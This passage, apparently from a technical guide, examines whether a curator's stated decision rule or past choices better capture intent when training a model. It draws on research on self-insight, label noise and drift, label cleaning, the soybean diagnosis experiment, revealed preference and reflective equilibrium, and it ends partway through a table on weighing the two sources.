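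Several features of the design may have raised the scores. Morris and colleagues excluded 16% to 22% of the people recruited for the first three studies, including those who failed comprehension checks or admitted to paying little attention. Participants were also told to notice how they were choosing, an instruction that an expert whose old decisions come from an archive would not have had. The averaging may also have raised the scores. The same averaging procedure was applied to the three kinds of reported weights, and if it used the strategy probabilities estimated from the choices, the choices helped determine which version of a person's report counted most. Morris and colleagues say that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results, but a developer who wants two independent models should fix the form of the stated rule in advance.

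On the other hand, any error in the fitted model would make an accurate report look inaccurate, so Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on accuracy. The study is good evidence against the claim that people can't report their weights, but it doesn't show how well a model built from those reports would predict new choices.

### Reasons that people overlook

Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were in plain view, whereas Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, were mostly interested in influences that people would not think of. They argued that when people are asked to explain a response, they name whatever cause seems plausible rather than looking inward at the actual one. Such an explanation can be right, but an outsider could have given the same one.

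In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Newell and Shanks argue that this doesn't show people were unaware of their reasons. People may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last. Someone who followed that rule would end up choosing the pair on the right and could truthfully say they had judged by quality.

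In a more systematic experiment, Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts in a job applicant's file, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their judgements. Observers, who saw only a brief description of each fact, said how it would affect their own judgements. The figures below are correlations across the five facts.

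| Judgement | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and observers had drawn on the same common beliefs, which happen to be correct for intelligence. But these correlations are between group averages. Each participant read only one file, so nobody could calculate that person's own weights or compare them with the person's report. With only five facts, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.85 to 0.91 by the usual formula. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

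Their study of a college teacher more closely resembles the curator's problem with fame. Participants watched an interview in which the teacher, who had a European accent, was either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Participants denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version even said that these features had made them like him less. A famous name could affect the curator's view of the evidence in the same way, and the curator would sincerely deny it.

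The two lines of research are therefore compatible. An expert may report fairly well how they weigh two listed features, yet miss the effect of presentation order or of one feature on how they perceive another. A curator may also misreport the influence of an author's fame, even when the name is in plain view, because the curator has a reason to deny it. Morris and colleagues expect self-reports to be less accurate where social biases are involved, since people may prefer not to notice these biases or not to admit them.

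### Bail decisions in two courts

Professionals may also have an official policy to recite when they explain their choices. English law requires magistrates deciding on bail to consider matters such as the seriousness of the alleged offence and the defendant's record and community ties. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of bail decisions in two London courts. One weighed all the relevant information, as due process would require. The other was a simple rule that followed earlier decisions or requests by the police, the prosecution or a previous bench. The simple rule predicted the magistrates' decisions better in both courts.

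Dhami found that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, which makes it harder to defend following the prosecution as a shortcut to the facts of each case. The study is some of the clearest evidence that professionals can follow a different policy from the one they are supposed to apply. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because Dhami compared the magistrates' decisions with the legal ideal, not with weights that each magistrate had stated. Some magistrates may have known how much they relied on the prosecution.

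### Direct questions in market research

Market researchers care more about predicting what people will buy than about insight, and stated weights have predicted choices well. In *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, Srinivasan and Park (1997) asked business students who were choosing between jobs how desirable each feature was and how much it mattered, then tried to improve the resulting model with conjoint analysis. The direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the combination, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2000) reviewed similar comparisons and found that most showed no significant advantage for conjoint analysis. Netzer and Srinivasan's later success with better direct questions is consistent with these results.

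Stated weights competed well here, though they almost always lost to Reilly and Doherty's fitted weights. One likely reason is that conjoint studies collect less data. They often have only a dozen or two judgements from each person, which makes the fitted weights noisy, whereas policy capturing may use a hundred or more. Market researchers also ask about each level of a feature, such as a salary of $80,000 or $100,000, so their direct questions can capture a preference that levels off, which a single number for "salary" can't. A developer with few labelled choices therefore has good reason to collect a detailed stated rule rather than assume the choice-derived model will be better.

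### From lay people to experts

Morris and colleagues got their encouraging figures from members of the public, who were choosing for themselves using tables that listed every attribute. An expert's cases often contain features that nobody has listed, as in the radiologist's diagnoses, and an expert with years of practice may decide quickly without noticing the steps. Experts can also find a respectable explanation for almost any decision in professional guidelines. But many experts have to justify their decisions to colleagues or train beginners, which gives them practice at explaining their reasons.

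Direct evidence on experts is limited and mixed. The stockbrokers' stated weights matched their fitted weights poorly, the doctors recognised their policies about half the time, and the flight instructors' interviews predicted about as well as the fitted weights. The nine proposal reviewers' criteria did not help a small language model, but that test had problems. Because each group had a different task and measure, these results can't show whether experts know themselves better or worse than lay people.

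There is also no known way to identify the experts who will describe themselves accurately. In the study by Morris and colleagues, participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and it was unrelated to their reasoning ability, their experience with homes or films, or how much insight they believed they had. Experience of renting homes is very different from professional training, but the result is a reason not to trust a stated rule just because the person stating it is confident.

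## Telling inconsistency from a lasting difference

If a curator's picks contradict the stated rule on 12 of 50 new pairs, some of the 12 may be slips that the curator would not repeat. The developer can estimate how many by having the curator decide some pairs twice, with no reminder of the first answer.

### How many errors noise can explain

The simplest model of label noise assumes that the curator has a steady policy, but that each answer has the same small probability *e* of coming out the wrong way round, independently of the others. Two answers to the same pair then differ if exactly one of them flips:

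P(two answers differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Even a perfect model of the policy can't predict the flips, so it will match only a fraction 1 − e of the curator's answers.

If the curator decides 75 pairs twice and changes 11 answers, the repeats differ 14.7% of the time. If e is the chance of a slip on each answer, solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.147 gives e = 0.08. A perfect model would then score about 92%, or about 4 errors on 50 new pairs. The probability of it making 12 or more is about 0.0005, so noise alone is a poor explanation for the rule's 12 errors. The written rules of R2, the shelter director in Pittsburgh, also made 12 errors in 50. If he was as steady as this curator, noise alone is a poor explanation for those errors too.

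The formula also gives a rough division of the errors. If the rule departs from the curator's policy on a share s of pairs, its expected error rate is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e. Setting this to 24% gives s = 0.19, so about nine of the 12 errors would come from lasting differences and about three from the curator's slips on pairs where the rule was right.

The figure of 0.0005 is uncertain. With only 75 repeats, e could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%, and at 14% a perfect model would make 12 or more errors about 4% of the time. The formula also assumes that the curator is equally consistent on every pair. The curator might instead always give the same answer on most pairs and choose at random on the rest. If so, a 14.7% rate of changed answers would mean that the curator chooses at random on 29% of pairs. A perfect model would get half of those wrong, or 14.7% of all pairs, and would make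 12 or more errors in 50 about 5.5% of the time. A cautious developer can replace e with the rate of changed answers, which is the highest error rate a perfect model can have as long as the curator follows the policy at least half the time on every pair.

Asking again about the 12 disputed pairs gives a clearer result. If the rule is right and the noise is even, all 12 answers were slips, and the curator will switch to the rule's answer on about 11 of them. If the rule is wrong on all 12, the curator will repeat about 11 of the original answers. If the curator is choosing at random on these pairs, about six answers will change. The developer should mix in pairs on which the rule matched the curator's choice, so that the curator can't guess which answers are in question.

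### Kidney choices repeated over ten sessions

The noise in real choices is very uneven. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used other features and showed the six repeated pairs twice per session.

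In the second study, participants went against their own usual answer 0.4% to 1.0% of the time on the three repeated pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. These rates correspond to e. Two answers from the same person would differ more often, roughly a fifth of the time on the least stable pair. Only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

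Close calls accounted for some of the instability. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, people changed their answers more often on controversial pairs whose two patients had similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in scores). Answers that went against a person's usual choice didn't appear to be rushed. On one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Complexity didn't explain much either, since the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features and people still gave the usual answer 99% of the time. Close calls make it harder to fit a model because they provide the most information about a person's weights but are also the least reliable.

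Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they did the same for an artificial decision-maker that always followed a fixed list of priorities. The table gives average agreement for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study (%) | Second study (%) |
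|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| Artificial decision-maker, different sessions | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Different people, all their sessions | 75.2 | 73.4 |

The artificial decision-maker never changed its policy, but the models of it disagreed on more than 11% of pairs because 60 choices were too few to determine the policy precisely. If the models erred independently, each was wrong on about 6% of pairs. A developer who fits a model to 60 choices should expect a similar error rate before attributing disagreements to the curator or the rule.

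Boerstler and colleagues take the lower agreement for real people as evidence that participants changed how they decided from one session to the next. The comparison doesn't show this, because the artificial decision-maker made no slips. Random slips in the training answers would also make a real person's models disagree more, even if the person's policy stayed the same. A better baseline would include slips at the rate seen on the repeated pairs.

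### When the expert's policy changes

If participants did change their policies, the simple formula fails because it assumes both answers come from the same policy. Suppose e is 0.08, but the curator changes their mind about 10% of pairs between the two rounds. The answers will then differ on about 22% of pairs, and the formula will estimate e as 0.12. The developer will expect six errors in 50 instead of four, and may dismiss part of a real gap as noise.

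Drift can also make a good rule seem inaccurate. If the curator repeats the pairs on the same afternoon, and doesn't just remember the first answers, the developer gets the correct value of 0.08. But if the test is three months later, after the curator has changed views on 10% of pairs, a rule that was perfect at the start will make about eight errors in 50.

Asking the same question a third time helps to separate noise from drift. If the first two answers differ because of noise, either could be the mistake, so the third is equally likely to match the first or the second. If the curator changed views between the first two, the third will usually match the second. V1, the Pittsburgh volunteer who changed views on charity size, would probably have shown this pattern. The nine reviewers of business proposals also changed many of their scores, but two rounds of scoring are too few to tell how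 much of the change was drift.

### Signs of a lasting difference

| Check | Label noise | Systematic divergence | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the same case again | The contradiction often disappears | The contradiction recurs | Later answers match each other but not the earlier ones |
| Direction | Contradictions go both ways | Most go the same way, such as towards famous authors | Most changes go the same way after a certain date |
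| Location | Mostly close calls | Cases where a particular feature or clause of the rule matters | Cases affected by the change of view |
| Prediction on new cases | No feature predicts which answers will contradict the rule | A feature or clause predicts them | The date helps to predict them |

Closeness alone is a poor test, since a modest lasting preference also changes only close decisions. The curator's taste for fame can reverse the order of articles A and B, which are 3 points apart under the stated rule, but probably not the order of two articles 30 points apart. The direction of the contradictions is more informative. If 11 of the 12 favour the more famous author, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about 0.6% of the time. Even then, the curator may have used fame only to break ties, because "undecided" was not an allowed answer.

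For numerical ratings, psychologists use a method called policy capturing instead of counting changed answers. It splits the variance of a judge's ratings into a systematic part, which follows a formula fitted to the ratings, and an unsystematic remainder (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021, *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*). In one of the paper's examples, from 1976, formulas were fitted to the ratings of 16 insurance managers, and their predictions had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with ratings of new job applicants. The formulas therefore explained between 20% and 49% of the variance (the squares of those correlations).

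Some of the rest can come from a missing feature or a formula of the wrong form rather than from noise, and that part would recur if the managers rated the same applicants again. Repeating cases gives a cleaner estimate of the noise, and a later study of faculty salaries repeated 25 of its 175 profiles for this reason.

Doherty and colleagues also object to the term "stable pattern noise", which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use in their 2021 book *Noise* for a judge's consistent differences from other judges. Doherty and colleagues call these differences the judge's policy and argue that they often reflect honest disagreement. A developer who treats them as noise may average away the expertise that the model was meant to capture.

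The opposite mistake is to find a motive behind ordinary inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues quote a warning from a 1973 study in which negotiators re-enacted a bitter strike at the Dow Chemical Company. When people notice that someone's words and deeds don't match, they tend to assume the person is acting out of self-interest. A curator who has contradicted the rule a few times may only have been inconsistent, so the developer should check the repeats before suggesting a hidden taste for famous names.

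However, a choice that recurs isn't necessarily deliberate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by difficult items, a labeller's stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. It gives the example of a labeller who knows little medicine and marks a true claim about vitamin D as false on two occasions. Repetition would make this error look like a policy, though a second labeller might expose it. A developer with only one expert has to ask the expert for reasons or check the facts.

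### Fitting a small tree to the disagreements

To find out which feature or clause causes a lasting difference, the developer can train a decision tree to separate the disagreement cases from the rest. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes a suitable algorithm, Ross Quinlan's ID3. It takes positive and negative examples, each described by the same list of attributes, and returns a tree of questions that separates them.

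The invented test in the section on comparing models had 100 pairs, and the curator's two models disagreed on 20 of them. The developer marks these 20 as positive and the other 80 as negative, then describes each pair by features such as the size of the rule's lead and which author is more famous. At each step, the algorithm chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty about whether a pair is positive. If p is the share of positive pairs, the uncertainty in bits is

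H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

With 20 positives in 100, H is 0.72. Suppose that asking whether the rule's lead is under 5 points divides the pairs into two groups of 50, with 18 positives in one and 2 in the other. The average uncertainty falls to 0.59. Asking whether the article that the rule ranks lower has the more famous author gives a group of 30 with all 20 positives and a group of 70 with none. This reduces the uncertainty to 0.28, so the tree asks about fame first. A second question then completes it:

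| Does the lower-ranked article have the more famous author? | Rule's lead | Pairs | Disagreement cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 70 | 0 |
| Yes | Under 5 points | 18 | 18 |
| Yes | 5 points or more | 12 | 2 |

The developer could have seen the difference between two weighted sums by comparing their formulas. The tree is more useful when one model is a long set of if-then rules or a language model. The tree should have only two or three questions, since a large one will fit a separate rule to every case.

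The tree describes a difference between two models, but the choice-derived model may have learned its side from noise. One check is to refit that model to random halves of the training picks and see whether fame ranks first each time. A stronger check is to ask the curator to decide new pairs of the kind in the second row. If the curator picks the more famous author in 24 of 30 new pairs, random choice is a very unlikely explanation (it would produce at least 24 such picks about 0.1% of the time), and slips from the stated rule are even less likely. If the contradictions recur but no question separates them from the other cases, the cause may be a feature that nobody recorded, as with the radiologist's diagnoses.

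### How automatic cleaning can remove the evidence

Developers often clean their labels before fitting a model, which can remove the pattern the comparison is meant to find. A well-known cleaning method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. It predicts each case's label with a model that has not seen that label. For each label, it averages the model's confidence in that label over the cases that carry it. It flags a case as a likely error if the model's confidence in a different label reaches the average for that other label.

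Suppose the curator listed 100 articles and rejected 300. Ninety of the listed articles have strong evidence, and the other ten have weak evidence but famous authors. The data doesn't include fame, so the model judges the ten by their weak evidence and gives each a 90% probability of being a reject. The average probability it gives the articles that the curator did reject is 85%, so the method flags all ten. If the developer deletes them, the remaining picks follow the curator's stated rule, and a model fitted to those picks will show no mismatch with it.

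Chew and colleagues point out that methods for correcting labels often assume that errors are random or depend only on the class of the item. That assumption fails for the curator's ten picks, which depend on who wrote the article. If the developer had recorded the writers' fame and the curator had made more such picks, the model might have learned the pattern and not flagged them. The risk of flagging consistent choices as errors is therefore greatest for rare patterns and missing features. It is safer to use the flags as a list of cases to ask the curator about again. The rule-derived model should never do the flagging, because it would mark every contradiction of the rule as an error.

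Older programs simplified rules in a similar way. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) ordered the parts of each learned rule by how many examples they covered. They regarded those that covered few as rare exceptions or, in noisy data, possible errors. For a set of lymph-node diagnoses, they kept only the most widely applicable part of each rule, which cut the number of parts from 12 to 4. Accuracy went from 81% to 82%. That is a good result for a diagnostic program, but it also means that accuracy may not fall when exceptions are removed, even though a mismatch may lie in those exceptions.

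### A second look at the reasons

The people who supplied the labels can often identify errors better than an automatic method. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and labeled whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label. They were not told who had written each reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

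One item stated that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and asked whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that this followed from the text and another that it contradicted the text, but both later rejected their own reasons. The other two said that the text gives only the lowest price, and they later stood by that.

Overall, the annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, and about 15% of the distinct labels counted as errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether other methods could find these errors, using the 100 labels that each method ranked as most suspicious. A random set of 100 labels would contain about 15 errors. Of the methods based on how a model's confidence changes during training, the best found 24. GPT-4, which could also read the reasons, found 46, and ranking labels by the other annotators' verdicts found 47.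 The researchers did not test confident learning, and current language models may well do better than GPT-4.

These "errors" are not purely noise. The annotators had read one another's reasons before reviewing their own, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague had a better argument. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the tendency to reject one's own labels varied greatly between the four annotators but hardly at all between items. Departures from the majority label depended more on the item than on the annotator. A self-critical expert will therefore seem to make more errors than an equally careful but complacent one.

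A developer could have the curator write a short reason for each pick, then show the same pairs again some weeks later and separately ask whether each reason is a good one. If the curator picks the same article again but rejects the reason "a name readers know", the pick is a habit rather than a slip, and one the curator doesn't endorse, at least when seeing it written down.

### The soybean experiment

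In a well-known experiment by Michalski and Chilausky, learned rules outperformed stated ones. A later look at the data shows how hard a lasting difference can be to interpret. The task was to diagnose diseased soybean plants from 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves and stem. The published analysis covered 15 diseases, with 290 plants for learning and 340 for testing.

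*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the two sets of rules. The stated rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made each diagnosis. The developers divided the signs into significant ones, worth 80% of a disease's score, and confirmatory ones, worth 20%. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface and a date in August or September. The confirmatory signs were low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature. A plant with every sign except low rainfall scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program ranked the disease with the highest score first and listed any other disease within 0.2 points of it as an alternative. A learning program produced the other set of rules by searching several hundred diagnosed cases for combinations of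 signs that distinguished each disease.

| Result on 340 plants | Rules stated by experts | Rules learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

In about a quarter of cases, the stated rules put the right disease on the list but ranked another one higher. The experts had evidently described most of the relevant signs, but the program weighted them incorrectly. The developers had supplied some of the weights themselves by assuming the 80% and 20% split, so part of the gap may come from errors in translating the experts' rules into the program.

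Michie tells a more dramatic version, based on a 1976 report, in which the stated rules were right for 83% of 376 plants and the learned rules misclassified only one. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen then worked on his rules until they reached 93%, before giving up and adopting the machine's rules for his own reference. The 376 plants included 36 with one of four diseases that the 1980 analysis left out, which explains the different totals but not why the percentages differ so much.

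Both versions measure whether the diagnosis is correct, not what the expert intended. A plant has a disease whatever the expert says, and Jacobsen presumably wanted the right answer, so he had good reason to abandon rules that performed worse. There is no such fact about whether a reading list should favour famous authors. The experiment also doesn't show that Jacobsen misdescribed his decisions, because it tested his rules against the plants' diagnoses, not against a record of his choices.

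Besides the diagnoses, the data included features of each plant, and some of these look wrong. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) reproduces a note that Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham wrote in 1991 after examining a public copy of the data and a second file from Michalski. The public copy listed 144 plants as having normal stems but also as having fallen over, a combination the data's definitions ruled out. Edwards concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no", and reversing them removed nearly all of these contradictions.

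Two of the stated rules also conflicted with the data on rainfall. For rhizoctonia root rot, the experts' rule required below-normal rainfall, but all ten plants in the public copy had above-normal rainfall. In Michalski's file, rainfall was above normal for ten plants, normal for six and below normal for one. Both files contradicted the rule, so Edwards reversed its rainfall condition.

For phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule called for normal or higher rainfall, and the learned rule called for normal or lower rainfall. The two files disagreed as well:

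| Rainfall for plants with phyllosticta leaf spot | Public copy | Michalski's file |
|---|---|---|
| Below normal | 4 | 0 |
| Normal | 6 | 9 |
| Above normal | 0 | 8 |

The public copy supports the learned rule, and Michalski's file supports the experts. If someone miscoded the rainfall in the public copy, the learning program would have learned the mistake and then scored well on test plants with the same mistake. Edwards first changed the rule to fit the data, then changed the data to fit the rule. The program identified 50% of the plants with the disease each time, so its accuracy could not show which change was right. She kept the data and changed the rule, but noted that there wasn't enough information to tell which was wrong.

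## Whether statements or choices should count as intent

Suppose repeated pairs have ruled out noise, and the curator reliably picks famous authors against the stated rule. The developer should make the model ignore fame if the rule shows the curator's intent, but add fame to the rule if the picks do. More picks of the same kind can't show which is right, because a curator who wants fame to count and one who wants it ignored could make the same picks.

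### Two curators with the same record

Both curators say "evidence counts double, novelty once, fame not at all". Their past picks are identical and fit 2E + N + 5F, and both chose article B over article A.

The first curator is dazzled by famous names, but would be embarrassed to see the pattern and would want the list to follow the rule. The second curator has learned that results from certain authors tend to hold up, and uses a well-known name as a sign of a good record, but forgot to mention records when stating the rule. If R is an author's record of reliability, the second curator wants 2E + N + 5R. Every author in the past pool happened to have the same score for R as for F, so the picks can't show which kind of curator made them.

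The first curator wants A, by 17 points to 14, so the developer should keep the rule and remove fame from the model of the curator's choices. The second wants B, by 19 to 17, so the developer should add R to the rule. In the second case, the fitted formula is closer to the curator's intent, although it would still give 5 undeserved points to a famous author with a poor record.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any actions are compatible with any reward function because some planner will always connect them. The first curator wants 2E + N and has a biased planner, while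 the second wants reliable authors and has a sensible one.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any reasonable explanation can be changed to say that the person wants the opposite and always acts against what they want. The new explanation predicts the same actions, and its program is hardly any longer. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act that way. To choose between explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people tend to want or which behaviour counts as a mistake.

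Stating a rule is also something the curator does, so inferring intent still requires assumptions after the statement is added to the record. The statement is evidence of intent only if people mostly mean what they say about their aims. The dispute over statements and choices is largely about which assumptions of this kind to accept.

### Choices as intent

The argument for choices has two premises. First, a pick commits the curator to something, which a statement doesn't do. Second, a pick can draw on knowledge that the curator can't put into words, as the radiologist's diagnoses apparently did. If both premises are true, the picks reflect what the curator wants better than statements that may merely sound good, so the model should follow the picks. Economists usually assume that revealed preferences, the ones that fit a person's choices, match the person's real interests. On this view,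 both curators should get B.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, accept this reasoning for a child who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But they identify five conditions that make choices less trustworthy:

- The person accepts a default instead of actively choosing.
- The options are complex.
- The person has little experience of the results.
- Someone is marketing one of the options.
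- The costs and benefits arrive at different times.

Much of their evidence comes from retirement saving. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up for it. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Employees were free to join or stay out under both systems, so enrolment can't simply reveal what they wanted.

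Choices can also contradict each other. In another of their examples, an investment costs 4 units of satisfaction and returns 6 one period later, and the person counts everything after the present at half its value. Well in advance, the person weighs a cost of 2 against a benefit of 3 and plans to invest. When the time comes, the cost counts in full, so the person weighs 4 against 3 and doesn't invest.

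Some of the five conditions apply to the curator as well. Publishers promote their famous authors, and a curator who never hears which results held up gets no useful feedback. The premise about commitment is also doubtful for choices people make only to train or test a model. The participants who chose between fictional kidney patients weren't committing themselves to anything.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) defend choice as the guide, discarding only the choices people make when they misperceive their options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Among the remaining choices, one option ranks above another, roughly, if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each,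 the two stay unranked. They avoid the problem of inferring hidden wants behind the choices by making no claim about them.

For the curator, the result depends on which picks the developer discards. Suppose the curator picks B when the names are visible and A when they are hidden. If names distort the curator's reading of the evidence, the picks made with names visible are faulty, and discarding them ranks A first. If names carry information about the records, the curator lacked relevant information when they were hidden, and discarding those picks ranks B first. If the developer keeps all the picks, neither A nor B ranks above the other.

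Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge, in a similar case, that patterns of choice can't resolve such a conflict. To decide which choices to discard, they accept other evidence, including a person's report that they overlooked or misunderstood something. So anyone who defends choices in this way has to consult statements.

### Statements as intent

The argument for statements is that an expert has to answer for the model's decisions, and can do so only if the model uses criteria the expert is willing to state and defend. Readers and rejected authors may ask the curator to justify the reading list, for example. On this view, the model should follow the stated rationale even if every pick shows some other preference, so both curators should get A. R2, the Pittsburgh shelter director, reasoned similarly when he chose principles over his case-by-case answers. The argument also applies to the London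 bail decisions, since a court that automated them would presumably want the legal criteria, not the magistrates' habit of following the prosecution.

Economists have traditionally given statements little weight because people can make them without acting on them. Beshears and colleagues describe a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to increase their contributions within two months, and almost none did. However, a statement can be sincere even when behaviour contradicts it. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again.

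Beshears and colleagues conclude that self-reports should have "some standing" without being taken at face value. They add that people sometimes make choices, as well as statements, to impress others, so the risk of posturing is no reason to trust choices alone. Statements also have a practical advantage, because a researcher can ask about choices nobody has yet had to make.

The second curator is a harder problem than cheap talk for the view that statements should count as intent. This curator would gladly defend using an author's record but left it out of the rule, so a developer who enforced the rule as written would be holding the curator to an oversight. A defender of statements can answer that the curator may notice the omission by looking at the picks, but that only the corrected statement has authority.

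That reply works for the second curator, but it means the original statement is open to revision. The developer can't tell whether a statement is complete without asking about the picks that contradict it, and by then the curator is reconsidering both the statement and the picks.

### Reconsidered verdicts as intent

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the same idea to justice in 1971 and called the resulting balance *reflective equilibrium*.

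The corresponding argument about intent is that the curator's rule and picks are both fallible evidence, and each can expose a mistake in the other. A verdict the curator reaches after seeing both, along with the relevant facts, draws on more information than either, so it should be the best guide. The first curator would disown the preference for fame and get A, while the second would remember to mention records and get B.

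Reconsideration appears to win clearly here because the thought experiment defines each curator's intent as what that curator would say on reflection. Someone who thinks choices are intent could insist that the first curator does want famous authors and is merely ashamed of it.

Reflection can also lead to different conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about the rational choice in a puzzle about risk after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Other research found that the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider reflective equilibrium underdefined and disputed, like other philosophical proposals for identifying what people want.

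Bernheim and Rangel further object that asking a person which of two conflicting choices should count only produces a third choice. Giving the third choice more authority is arbitrary, and asking the person whether to defer to it produces a fourth. Their example is someone who would choose one option in advance and the other at the moment of decision. Any choice about which should count also has to be made in advance, so it shares the detached viewpoint of the earlier choice. Similarly, when a curator and the developer review a conflict between the curator's rule and choices, the curator is likely to be in the same frame of mind as when writing the rule, thinking about policy and aware of being observed. The curator may disown fame as a criterion for that reason alone.

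These objections are strong against the claim that a reconsidered verdict *is* the expert's intent. They are weaker against the claim that it is better evidence of intent than the original statement or picks, since the curator now knows about the conflict and didn't before. The developer can also test a verdict by presenting the conflict in a different order, or by asking again after several weeks of ordinary picking. A verdict that kept changing with the presentation would suggest that the curator had no settled intent. A later section covers how people actually revise conflicting choices.

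### No settled intent

The curator may never have formed a view about fame. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. These people probably had no exact price in mind beforehand and came up with one when asked.

On this account, the curator has many partial preferences, each comparing situations that differ in one respect. The curator prefers strong evidence to weak evidence, a trusted author to an unreliable one, and a new voice to a familiar one. Each preference is clear in ordinary cases, but the curator has never worked out how to trade them off in a case like A and B, and different questions may lead to different trade-offs.

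There may also be several equally good ways to make a person's preferences consistent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes repairing inconsistent preferences with as few changes as possible. Suppose the curator prefers article X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Reversing any one of these preferences gives a consistent ranking, so three repairs are tied, and each puts a different article first. The proposed algorithm returns all three, and the curator's existing preferences give no reason to choose one over the others.

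*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a broader objection to treating human preferences as the basis of AI alignment, whether as facts about people, a source of knowledge or a standard for action. If preferences aren't the basis, neither statements nor choices can settle what a machine should do.

One objection is that people are often very consistent. In the repeated kidney comparisons, participants almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs. The curator would presumably reject a retracted article however the developer phrased the question. A defender can accept this and limit the claim to hard cases. The limited claim would still matter a lot when comparing the two models, because hard cases are likely to be common among the cases where the models disagree.

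If the curator has no settled view, someone still has to choose between A and B. The developer can ask the curator to decide, but should record the answer as a new decision, with its date and reasons, because it would be misleading to present it as what the curator had wanted all along.

### Putting numbers on trust

A developer might try to avoid the philosophical dispute by estimating how often each source is right. Suppose that, before consulting either source, the developer considers A and B equally likely to be what the curator wants. Suppose also that the rule is wrong for 10% of pairs, the choices are wrong for 20%, and the errors are independent.

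| Rule | Choices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
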